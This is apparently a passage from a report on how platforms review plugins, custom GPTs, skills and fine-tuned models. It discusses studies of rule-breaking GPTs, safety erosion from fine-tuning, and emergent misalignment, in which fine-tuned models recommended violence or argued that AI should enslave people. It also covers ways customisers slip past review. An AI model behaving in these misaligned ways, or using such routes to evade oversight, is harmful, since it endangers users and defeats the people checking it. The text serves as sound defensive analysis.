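A plugin is even easier to change. Apple receives the program that users will install, whereas OpenAI keeps only the definitions of Repair Diary's tools, which run on the association's server. The association could alter `send_letter` to send an advertiser a copy of every letter, without changing the tool's name, description or inputs. OpenAI's scans after publication compare the definitions, so they would probably miss this change.

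Reviewers of phone apps face a similar problem to a lesser degree. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Lex Friedman, who points out that many apps take content and features from their makers' servers and can behave differently the day after approval. Friedman concludes that review works best with app makers who are trying to follow the rules. Still, Apple has examined at least one part of a phone app, and that part stays the same until the next update. With an MCP plugin, the reviewer may not be able to see any of the code behind its tools.

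A plugin's instructions are also in plain language, which makes them easy to read but hard to test. Unlike an ordinary app's store description, a tool's description affects what happens when someone uses it, because the model relies on it to decide when to call the tool. If the association wrote that `add_repair` was for "any problem at home", the model might create a repair record when a member mentioned a quarrel with a flatmate, even if the code had no errors. OpenAI therefore forbids descriptions that encourage the model to use a tool more broadly than the plugin's purpose requires, but someone still has to judge whether a description is too broad. The answer may depend on which other plugins the user has connected, and the reviewer cannot test every combination.

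Finally, a model may respond differently each time it receives the same request. Asked to write to the landlord, it might draft a letter at once or first ask which repair the member means. Either would be sensible, but a reviewer comparing the result with the test case could mark the second as a failure. If each of the five positive cases succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five will succeed in only about 77% of reviews (0.95⁵). According to one rejection message quoted on OpenAI's forum, the cases must pass on both the web and mobile versions of ChatGPT, which makes ten runs and lowers the figure to about 60%. Such variation may explain some of the rejections that customisers could not reproduce.

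Rare faults cause the opposite problem. If Repair Diary sent a letter without the member's approval once in every hundred attempts, a reviewer who tried the request eight times would have only an 8% chance of seeing the fault. A 95% chance would take about 300 attempts. That many attempts would be tedious for a person but easy to automate, so it would make sense for a directory to have software repeat the test cases many times and leave the doubtful results to its reviewers.

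### How many reviewers a directory needs

The number of tools limits how much attention reviewers can give each one. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, a count by PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such tools, found that ChatGPT's directory grew by 13,066 tools, from 7,148 to 20,214, between early May and the end of June 2026. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a tool's description, call the tool and compare the result with its label, one pass over the new tools would take about 2,180 hours. Finishing that in the same eight weeks would require about seven reviewers working 40 hours a week.

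Apple's past practice gives some idea of whether ten minutes per tool is realistic. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) reported from court documents that Apple had 500 human reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows 12 minutes for each submission, which is a whole app or update. A ChatGPT connector had about ten tools on average by the end of June, so ten minutes per tool comes to nearly two hours for a typical connector. If OpenAI instead spent 12 minutes on each of the 919 connectors that ChatGPT gained in the period, one person could review them all with time to spare.

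A company of OpenAI's size could easily afford seven reviewers, but more thorough or repeated reviews would require more staff. If each tool needed three passes because of rejections and corrections, the directory would need about 20 people. If a security specialist spent two days examining each new connector, it would need 46 people, who would also need access to the customisers' servers. These figures exclude reviews of changes to tools already in the directory. The workload may be why Anthropic runs only a functional test, and only on selected connectors.

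Volume can strain even a large and experienced review team. At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple said that it was receiving more than 1,000 app submissions an hour (Burkhardt, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, 2026). A month earlier, Apple had said that its review had "seamlessly scaled" to handle the surge in apps made with AI. But several small and mid-sized game studios, all anonymous, told Mobilegamer.biz that in October approvals they expected within 24 to 48 hours were sometimes taking several weeks (*App Store review times are being dragged down*, 2026). They had not seen the same slowdown at Google.

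Developers can work within these limits by using tiered review, in which software checks every submission and people examine a smaller group more carefully. If OpenAI sent only a tenth of the new tools to its seven reviewers, they could spend 100 minutes on each instead of ten. Choosing that tenth is difficult. If a directory chooses by usefulness, as Anthropic's does, a powerful but rarely used connector gets only automated screening.

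Developers could instead choose which tools to review by the damage each could do. By PromptArmor's count, the number of ChatGPT tools labelled as able to delete or overwrite data, or otherwise do something destructive, rose by 1,617 over the same eight weeks. Five reviewers could between them spend an hour on each additional tool. That looks manageable, and it would direct attention to tools such as `send_letter`, whose effects a user cannot undo. But customisers supply the labels, and they may get them wrong or misstate them to avoid scrutiny. The automated checks would therefore have to be good at finding destructive tools with harmless labels.

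Friedman proposes to choose by the app maker's record instead, with a programme for trusted developers. He argues that reviewing small corrections to established apps takes time away from catching fake ones. OpenAI already does something similar on a small scale. Once it has approved an app's use of embedded external web pages, that use alone no longer sends later versions back through its more sensitive review. A general exemption for trusted customisers would be riskier. The developers of the 59,000 apps that Apple removed had also passed review once, and anyone planning the same trick would have a reason to build up a good record first.

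## Judging whether review works: the evidence from the GPT Store

The GPT Store has been open for almost three years, so outsiders have had time to examine what passed OpenAI's review. Two research teams have done so on a large scale, and their results seem to conflict. One found that 58.7% of the custom GPTs it tested broke OpenAI's rules at least once, while the other identified only about 0.27% of a far larger collection as misused.

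### Testing custom GPTs in conversation

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules at the time, which prohibited GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, academic dishonesty or compromising other people's privacy. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking", and found 821 GPTs. They excluded 19 that had no description and lost another 20 to technical failures, leaving 782.

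The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o model write test prompts to suit each GPT's title and description. Each GPT received five direct requests for something the relevant rule forbids. A homework GPT, for example, might be asked to write an essay for the user to hand in. The team also wrote indirect prompts, which used stories or role-play, but left them out of the main study, partly because people could not agree on how to judge the replies. When three of the researchers independently labelled a sample, their agreement was 0.83 for direct prompts and 0.13 for indirect ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

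GPT-4o also judged the replies. OpenAI's rules were very short, so the researchers expanded each one into a list of prohibited and permitted behaviour for the judge to apply. To check the judge, one researcher labelled 40 replies without seeing its verdicts. The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.975. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged replies that were real violations with the share of real violations that the judge flagged. Here the score amounts to one disagreement in 40, which is a good result, but with so few replies the judge's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 13%.

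A GPT counted as compliant only if every tested reply complied. By this rule, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% among romantic GPTs, about two-thirds among academic ones and 7.4% among cybersecurity ones. Popular GPTs failed at almost the same rate as less popular ones, so reviewing only the most-used GPTs would not have focused effort on those most likely to fail.

Writing the prompts and judging the replies cost $10.06 in total, or just over a cent per GPT. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that five minutes of a human reviewer's time would cost about $1.25. At just over a cent each, OpenAI could have tested all the roughly 159,000 GPTs active in early 2024 for about $2,000, plus the cost of generating the GPTs' replies.

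### Screening the whole store

In *GPTRACKER* (2025), Shen, Shen and colleagues tried to cover as much of the store as possible. Every two weeks from March 2024, their software searched it for each of the 10,000 most common English words. By late October it had collected 755,297 GPTs. OpenAI limits how many messages an account can send, so the team could not chat with every GPT. They started with the text on each one's public page: the name, the description and the conversation starters, which are sample questions that the customiser provides for new users.

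The language model GPT-4o mini scored this text for each of eleven kinds of forbidden use, including malware, fraud, hate speech and pornography. The team averaged the scores from three runs and kept the 3,166 GPTs that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. It had chosen this cut-off by comparing scores with hand-labelled examples. Two of the researchers then read the pages of these GPTs and counted one as misused only if both thought it was. They counted 2,051 as misused, or about 0.27% of the collection.

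This procedure probably undercounts. In the hand-labelled sample, the cut-off missed about 17% of the misused GPTs, and the sample included no GPTs that had scored below 0.5. Misuse also can't be detected from a listing if the customiser hides what the GPT is for. Shen and colleagues therefore also checked the web domains shown on GPTs' pages, and found 446 GPTs with domains that several security companies had labelled malicious. Adding all of these to the total would raise the rate to only 0.33%.

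The team then tried the conversation starters of 1,314 misused GPTs and found that many did not do what their pages offered. GPTs that used no tools answered 46% of the hate-speech prompts and 84% of the malware prompts. "Misused" in this study therefore means that a GPT's page advertises a forbidden purpose, even if the underlying model often refuses to serve it.

### Why both rates can be right

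The two studies' rates describe different groups of GPTs. Rodriguez and colleagues looked where they expected to find violations, and the 459 GPTs that failed their test would make up only 0.06% of Shen and colleagues' collection. Rodriguez and colleagues' overall rate also depends on how many GPTs they took from each of their three areas. If each area's failure rate had stayed the same, equal numbers from all three would have given an overall rate of about 57%, while taking half from cybersecurity and a quarter from each of the others would have given about 45%.

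The teams also counted different things. Shen and colleagues had no separate category for romantic companionship or ordinary homework cheating, although they counted tools for evading AI-writing detectors as fraud. They left out legal, financial and medical advice because they found OpenAI's rules on these subjects increasingly unclear. Neither team measured what GPTs' actions did with personal data. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) covers that subject.

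How thoroughly reviewers test a GPT also matters. One popular GPT in Rodriguez and colleagues' sample was presented as a tool for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay when asked. It failed their test, though a reviewer who read only its page would have found nothing wrong.

Other definitions produce different rates. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier manual review that found eight misused GPTs among 1,000, or 0.8%. *Unsafe by Design*, a study of 14,904 custom GPTs, found that over 95% lacked adequate protection against threats such as users extracting their hidden instructions. That rate measures how well GPTs withstand hostile users, and an honest customiser's GPT could easily fail the test.

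Readers often lose these distinctions when they repeat a figure. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated summary in the organisation's AI incident monitor, applies the 58.7% to custom GPTs in general. The study supports that figure only for GPTs found by searching for words like "girlfriend" and "homework".

If a GPT counts as failing after a single broken rule, the failure rate also depends on the number of prompts. If each reply independently has the same chance *p* of breaking a rule, a GPT has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* prompts and a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of failing at least once.

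| Chance that one reply violates | GPTs failing after 1 prompt | After 5 prompts | After 20 prompts | After 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% | almost 100% |

If every reply from each of the 782 GPTs had a 16% chance of containing a violation, that would be enough to produce the 58.7% violation rate. Under the same assumption, testing each GPT with one prompt would have given a rate of 16%, and testing each with ten would have given 83%.

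Real GPTs are not equally prone to breaking the rules, as the gap between romance and cybersecurity GPTs shows. At the other extreme, if some GPTs always broke the rules and the rest never did, one prompt per GPT would have been enough to reach the full 58.7%. The true one-prompt rate must lie between 16% and 58.7%. A violation rate therefore means little without the number of prompts used, and the share of individual replies that broke a rule is a useful second figure.

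The rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies, about 12% of compliant GPTs would fail a five-prompt test. It seems to have wrongly flagged fewer on cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed in total.

### Inherited and added violations

A custom GPT can break a rule because its customiser made it do so, or because the base model would have done the same without any customisation. Only the customiser's additions are specific to the GPT under review. To separate the two, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, running first GPT-4 and then GPT-4o. They obtained results for 688 of the 782 sets of prompts. GPT-4 and the custom GPT had the same overall result in 93% of cases:

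| | GPT-4 alone failed | GPT-4 alone passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 |

The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. By these counts, 55.5% of the custom GPTs failed, and GPT-4 without customisation failed 52.6% of the same tests. Customisation raised the overall failure rate slightly, but the base model also failed in 348 of the 382 cases (91%) where the custom GPT did.

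The missing results weaken this finding a little. Of the 94 sets of prompts that the researchers could not rerun, 77 belonged to GPTs that had failed, a much higher share than among the sets they did rerun. But even if GPT-4 had passed all 77, it would still have failed in 348 (76%) of the 459 cases where a custom GPT failed.

Listing review cannot fix a fault that every variant inherits from the base model. If OpenAI had rejected the document-search GPT for writing an essay, its users could have asked ChatGPT for the same essay. Applying that standard consistently would have meant rejecting many harmless GPTs, and their customisers could have done little except add instructions that the model might not follow. The base-model developer has to correct such a fault in the model or the filters around it, where one change reaches every hosted variant, or decide that the rule is too broad. An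 essay-writing assistant breaks the researchers' expanded version of the academic rule, but OpenAI may never have meant to forbid one.

The comparison works less well for romance. OpenAI's rule prohibited GPTs *dedicated* to romantic companionship. A GPT listed as a virtual girlfriend broke that rule even before anyone used it, but ordinary ChatGPT does not become a companionship product by going along with a romantic request. Some of the violations that look inherited in the table were therefore choices by customisers. A reviewer could have recognised these GPTs from their titles, and Rodriguez and colleagues found them by searching the store for "girlfriend".

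Several romantic GPTs also produced things that ordinary ChatGPT did not in the same tests, such as explicit romantic personas and links to outside services advertising similar chatbots. Shen and colleagues found that GPTs that called outside services answered forbidden requests more often in some categories, though they saw this in only 49 conversations. A more serious case came to light in October 2026. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that a custom GPT posing as an official OpenAI model had directed users to malware.

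Reviewers can look for what a variant adds by sending the same prompts to it and to the base model, then examining the cases where only the variant fails. Shen and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to OpenAI. In Rodriguez and colleagues' data, it would have reduced the number of GPTs to review from 382 to 34. Some of those 34 probably differed from GPT-4 only by chance, so reviewers would need to repeat the tests. They would also have to screen each listing for forbidden purposes, as Shen and colleagues did, because the comparison would miss virtual girlfriends whenever the base model also produced flirtatious replies.

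### What OpenAI did with reports

Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024. Two weeks later, 1,316 of them (73%) were gone, the largest wave of removals the team had seen. Many had been in the store for months. Five customisers had also published similar GPTs after losing earlier ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues had much less success. OpenAI answered their email after five days, expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting each GPT separately, which was impractical for so many. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared, including ones for simulating romantic partners, cheating on academic work and giving teenagers sexual guidance.

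The difference may have depended on who read the email, but the lists also differed. Every GPT on Shen and colleagues' list advertised a forbidden purpose on its page, so OpenAI could check it quickly. Many GPTs on the other list had only behaved as ChatGPT did, so removing them would have achieved little.

In September 2024, Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* also described more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break OpenAI's policies. Survey articles like this one cannot provide a violation rate, because reporters collect offenders and do not count the GPTs that comply, but they can show what an ordinary user would come across. OpenAI was promoting at least three of the apparent violators on its front page, including one, used more than 50,000 times, for evading AI-writing detectors. According to Shen and colleagues, that page showed only about 200 GPTs.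 One person spending five minutes on each could have checked them all in about two working days, so the size of the store does not explain this failure.

After Gizmodo sent OpenAI its list, the pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers disappeared. Popular cheating tools and GPTs offering medical advice remained, some still on the front page. OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had acted against GPTs that violated its policies. The company may have read its rules on cheating and medical advice more narrowly than the reporters did, or it may not have finished checking the list.

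Reports by ordinary users may get less attention than a list from researchers or a journalist. The campaign group CCDH tested OpenAI's European reporting form while posing as a 13-year-old girl, and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. However, these reports were about ChatGPT's own answers, not custom GPTs.

### OpenAI's account of its enforcement

OpenAI described its checks in a report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act. Automated systems examined a custom GPT when its owner first made it shareable and again when the owner submitted it to the store. Other software looked for GPTs impersonating known brands, and human investigators searched for particular kinds of abuse, such as fraud. OpenAI could keep a GPT off the store's front page, remove it from the store or restrict its use to its owner. It could also close repeat offenders' accounts.

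The automated checks relied largely on the technology behind OpenAI's public moderation service, which detects content such as harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. A GPT that offers to be someone's girlfriend or write their essays does not clearly fit any of these categories. That may be one reason so many of these GPTs were easy to find.

OpenAI cited a 42% improvement in this technology on an internal test as evidence of accuracy, but an improvement over the previous version does not show how many violating GPTs the checks missed. Counts of enforcement actions can also rise without OpenAI having found more violations. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and the company classes some warnings as suspensions.

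Judging the review requires knowing how many violating GPTs it rejected. Suppose the only violating GPTs it let in were the 2,051 that Shen and colleagues found. If it had rejected 20,000 more, it would have caught 91% of all violators. If it had rejected only 200, it would have caught 9%. Outsiders would see the same store in both cases. A base-model developer can estimate its own catch rate by having staff submit variants that deliberately break the rules and counting how many get through. The test should also include acceptable variants that resemble violations, since a review that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

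### Studies of newer directories

The GPT Store studies concern older models and a type of product that OpenAI is now retiring. Current models may not share the old ones' faults, and plugins may break the rules at a different rate. Violations inherited from the base model still need to be separated from those that customisers add, because plugins also run on a model that their customisers did not make.

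Researchers have begun to study skills and MCP servers, mostly in independent directories. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared three skill marketplaces whose automatic scanners had flagged 46.8%, 23.0% and 6.0% of skills as malicious or suspicious. It then checked 2,887 flagged cases to see whether each skill made sense as part of the software project it came from. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. A malicious skill inside an equally malicious project might pass this check, so it does not prove the others safe. But a directory that blocked everything its scanner flagged would probably reject many honest customisers.

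Confirmed cases are rarer, at least in some collections. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious based on their behaviour. It also cites a warning from Cisco that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in one marketplace, about a fifth of the skills there. An attack can therefore make the rate in one marketplace much higher than the average across marketplaces.

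Removals also distort such figures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) covered 31,132 skills but had to exclude another 7,353 because their files had already disappeared. According to the study, malicious skills were probably more common among the excluded ones, since marketplaces and users remove such skills once they notice them. A directory that removes bad listings quickly will look better in a snapshot than one that leaves them up, even if its initial review is no stricter.

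The largest count for MCP servers concerns advertising. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) drew servers from 41 directories, including Anthropic's, and from other public traces such as software packages. In November 2026 they found evidence of advertising on 579 of the 101,363 servers they could open without signing in (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the ads they collected were explicitly labelled, for example as "sponsored". The 0.57% rate combines servers from all the sources, many of them outside any reviewed directory, so it cannot show how well Anthropic's review works.

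None of these studies measures how many listings in OpenAI's or Anthropic's current directory break the company's rules, though doing so would be feasible. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) counted 888 apps in OpenAI's directory in early May, up from 122 in December 2025, and PromptArmor's figures show it growing quickly after that. The paper also found that some apps compose their messages to the model while running, so inspecting the code before publication cannot reveal everything the model will receive. Whoever measures violations would therefore have to use the apps, and OpenAI is better placed than outside researchers to do so because it already has the test accounts that customisers supplied for review.

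## Reviewing a fine-tuned model

A plugin or a custom GPT runs on an unchanged base model, so the base-model developer's pre-release safety tests still apply to part of it. Fine-tuning produces a model with new weights, which nobody has tested, so whoever hosts the training has to review the result as a new model. The host can screen the customiser's training examples, change how the training works, test the finished model before release, and monitor it once people use it.

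### How harmless examples weaken safety

Suppose the tenants' association fine-tunes a model on 500 requests from members, each paired with a good letter to the landlord. Training makes those letters more probable by minimising the average of −log *p*(letter | request) over the 500 examples, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the paired letter. Because the average covers only these examples, it doesn't reward the model for still refusing to write a letter that threatens a landlord's children. Every example also shows the model doing as it was asked, so its tendency to refuse may weaken as the letters improve.

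In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety...* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called fine-tuning services "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in base models in a policy brief.

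GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but later ones have the same weakness. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of writing database queries. Before the training it answered none of the harmful requests in their test, and afterwards it answered 12.4%. They also trained three smaller models with published weights on three harmless tasks:

| Model | Harmful requests answered before training | After training on database queries | After training on school maths | After training on chat summaries |
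|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% |

Fine-tuning on chat summaries did the most damage to all three models, and fine-tuning on school maths did the least. A reviewer could hardly have predicted this from reading the training examples. The models also differed greatly before fine-tuning. Mistral already answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests, so a reviewer who tested only the fine-tuned model would blame the customiser for much behaviour that came from the base model.

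Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. In their tests, the effectiveness of both attacks and defences varied greatly between models. A host that has measured the effect on one base model therefore needs to measure it again for each new base model it offers.

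### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance recommending violence or arguing that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers selected the eight questions, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary conversation.

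In one control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it to teach a security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. What the models learned seems to have depended on the intention the examples implied, but a filter that looks for dangerous code would treat both sets of examples alike. In *Nature* in January 2026, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models.

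In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice in fields such as health and car maintenance. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that predicted whether it would misbehave in this way, and they associated this pattern with a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the problem.

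The customiser in such a case may simply have been careless. A garage that trained an assistant on its old repair advice, some of it wrong, would expect a few wrong answers about brakes, but it would have no reason to ask the assistant about ruling the world. The host is more likely to discover changes in how the assistant answers on other subjects, provided that the host's tests cover them.

### Screening the training data

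Screening is the first and cheapest of the four interventions, because it can stop a job before anyone pays for training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of each customiser's training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customiser which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. The page lists only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so Microsoft may since have changed the procedure for newer models.

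This kind of check works well on material that a customiser included without noticing. If the tenants' association trained its model on years of unedited messages from members, those messages might well include abuse and occasional threats. The association would learn that its data had failed the check for violence, and could remove the violent messages and try again. Microsoft's sample message lists only the categories, though, so the association would have to find the offending examples itself. It might also have to delete messages it had good reason to keep, such as members' reports of landlords' threats.

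The number of training examples affects how closely anyone can review them. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50, which a person could read in an hour. Google suggests at least 100 to 500. Reviewing larger collections requires software, perhaps with a person reading a sample.

The base-model developer may be unable to see the data used to fine-tune its model. Microsoft says that OpenAI does not see the training data of customers who fine-tune OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. When Anthropic offered fine-tuning of its Claude 3 Haiku model through Amazon in 2024, it promised that customers' data would stay within their Amazon accounts. Companies with confidential records want this privacy, but it leaves screening to the cloud host.

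Data screening is not enough on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, database queries, maths problems and chat summaries weakened the models, and even a perfect filter for harmful text would have let this data through. Customisers who mean harm can also defeat screening.

### Changing the training process

Because the host runs the training, it can protect the model's existing behaviour while the model learns the new task. The simplest way is to mix in safety examples, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. The training then minimises

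*L*(customiser's examples) + λ · *L*(safety examples),

where *L* is the average error on each set and λ sets how much the safety examples count. With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. A high λ preserves more of the refusals but can leave the model worse at the customiser's task. Other methods restrict how far the weights may move, or prepare the base model in advance so that later training does less damage.

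Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model from Meta, which they trained to write database queries:

| Method | What the host does | Harmful requests answered | Score on the query task (of 100) | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 15.4% | 99.4 | None |
| Vaccine | Prepares the base model in advance | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 hours |
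| Lisa | Adds safety examples to the training | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 hours |
| ConstrainedSFT | Limits changes to how answers begin | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 hours |
| STAR-DSS | Adjusts the training piece by piece within each answer | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 hours |

The researchers were promoting their own method and ran the competing methods themselves, which may have put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Still, the differences are large enough to matter to a host. Adding safety examples lowered quality on the customiser's task by about five points and removed less than a quarter of the harmful answers. The method that removed them all added more than two hours of graphics processor time to a job that might otherwise finish in minutes.

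Despite Vaccine's weak result here, preparing the model in advance has a practical advantage, because the base-model developer does the work once and never has to see a customer's data. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) tested Vaccine alongside Booster, a method that simulates a harmful training step and adjusts the model's weights so that such a step has little effect. It also tested the two combined, which requires about four times as much computation for each step of safety training. After training on data that included harmful examples, the combination produced the least harmful content, while a version using Booster alone refused most often, on five of ten harmful requests.

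The test used only ten requests and a single run, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and Akram and colleagues describe their result only as an observed pattern. Even at 81%, the model would fail to refuse about one in five harmful requests, leaving them for another safeguard to catch. Developers who publish their weights also want training that resists later modification, but their problem is harder because they have no control over the later training.

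Base-model developers have published little about how they review fine-tuned models. Anthropic said in 2024 that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. A customer would need test results for the same model before and after fine-tuning to check this.

### Testing the finished model

Tests of the finished model measure the effects of training, even when the training examples looked harmless. After each fine-tuning job, OpenAI assesses the new model in 13 categories, which include hate, threats, violence, self-harm, sexual content, sensitive data, help with illegal acts and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has a threshold for failed answers. If the model exceeds any of these thresholds, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customiser which categories were responsible.

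Microsoft does something similar by simulating a conversation with the new model and scoring the answers for the same four kinds of harm it looks for in the data. Customers cannot change the thresholds. They do not pay for the training if the model fails, which is fair to honest customers but also makes repeated attempts cheap. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable". That protects customers' data, but if a model that passed later causes harm, nobody can check the answers to see how close it came to failing.

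Google leaves more of this to the customiser. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation after training, in which the customiser chooses what to measure, with fluency as the example. The guide describes no safety check of the data or the finished model. Google may run one anyway, but a customiser should not count on it. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, customers can ask for changes to some of the safeguards on two of Amazon's Nova models, but not to the controls that protect children and privacy. That setting concerns how a model filters content, so it does not replace a test of what fine-tuning has done to the weights.

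OpenAI's 13 categories mostly concern the content of individual answers. A model trained to write insecure code, or to give tenants the wrong deadline for an appeal, might pass in every category. An emergently misaligned model might also pass if the test did not include the kind of open question that reveals the problem. OpenAI therefore advises customisers to run their own evaluations. It scheduled its own evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026 and now directs customers to Promptfoo, an outside product, according to its list of retirements.

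A fixed threshold can also miss an increase in failures caused by fine-tuning. If the base model fails on 1% of requests in a category and the variant fails on 4%, the training has quadrupled the failure rate, but the variant would still pass a threshold of 5%. Running the same test on both models, as in a review of custom GPTs, would reveal the increase.

Safety tests can also reject models built by honest customisers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customiser had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing them. The model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customiser then reran an earlier job, whose model had passed, with the same examples and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected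 jobs. One thread cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests a precaution. Before adopting a changed test, a host can run it on a set of variants that it has already approved and look into any that fail.

Testing a fine-tuned model thoroughly can cost more than training it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) listed prices of $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for training and $15 per million for the finished model's output. At those prices, a small training job with three passes through 50 examples of 500 tokens each would have cost about $1.90. Generating 500-token answers to 330 test requests would have cost about $2.50, not including the cost of judging them. This is trivial for a large customer, but a host that offers cheap fine-tuning to thousands of small customers has to include the cost of testing in its price or test less.

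The host must also make sure it tests the model that people will use. OpenAI saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data, each with different weights, and a customiser can use any of them. A customiser can also fine-tune an already fine-tuned model, so approval of the first version is little evidence that the second is safe. Google recommends that customisers turn off or minimise a tuned model's "thinking", the reasoning it writes before an answer. Safety tests of the base model with its thinking on would then be a poor guide to the tuned model's behaviour, even if fine-tuning had hardly changed the weights.

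### Auditing agents

Standard tests use the same questions for every model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini tried a more flexible approach in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent could read examples, question both models and follow up anything odd before giving the fine-tuning job a risk score.

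Researchers tested an auditing agent on eight kinds of harmful fine-tuning that ordinary content screening of the data had missed, and on five harmless fine-tuned models, running more than 1,400 audits in total. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless jobs were flagged, the best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful ones. It had more trouble with training that had slightly weakened a model's safety by accident.

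Whether 1% is a tolerable false-alarm rate depends on how rare harmful jobs are. Suppose a host receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 50 are harmful. The agent would flag about 28 of the harmful jobs and about 100 harmless ones, so only around one flagged job in five would be harmful. Blocking every flagged model would be unfair to the customisers whose jobs were harmless. Sending the 128 flagged jobs to a human reviewer would be manageable, however, and much better than asking someone to review all 10,000.

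### Repairing a model that fails

When a model fails, OpenAI and Microsoft tell the customiser to revise the training data and try again. That advice helps little if the data were harmless, because the customiser has nothing obvious to remove. The host could instead repair the model by training it briefly on safe behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues found that very little extra training may be enough to restore a model's refusals. They assembled 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and used an algorithm to select the single pair that best restored the original model's refusals without disturbing the new task. They trained the weakened model on that pair ten times. The three smaller models became at least as safe as they had been before any fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because that is the minimum OpenAI accepts. Its harmful answers fell from 12.4% back to zero, while its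 score on database queries went from 100.0 to 99.8 and its score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. The repair took about a minute of computing time.

One proposed explanation is that the weight changes that restore refusals lie along a few directions, almost opposite to the changes caused by harmful training. A small change along these directions can therefore undo much of the damage.

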